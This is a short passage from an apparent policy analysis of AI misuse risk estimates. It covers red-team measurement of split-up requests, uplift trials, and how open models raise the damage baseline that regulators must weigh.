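The model handles split-up requests best, because a red team can measure how long they take. The figures for the number of attackers and for society's defences are still expert estimates. Dual-use help would need a new curve, which trials could estimate by giving novices an AI model that answers only permitted questions.

Other companies' models create a baseline problem that better estimates can't solve. In the example, the open model raises annual damage from $15 million to $44 million, and that increase becomes part of the baseline for every later assistant. To judge whether $44 million is tolerable, a regulator has to add up the risk across all models, including those whose makers publish no safety case.
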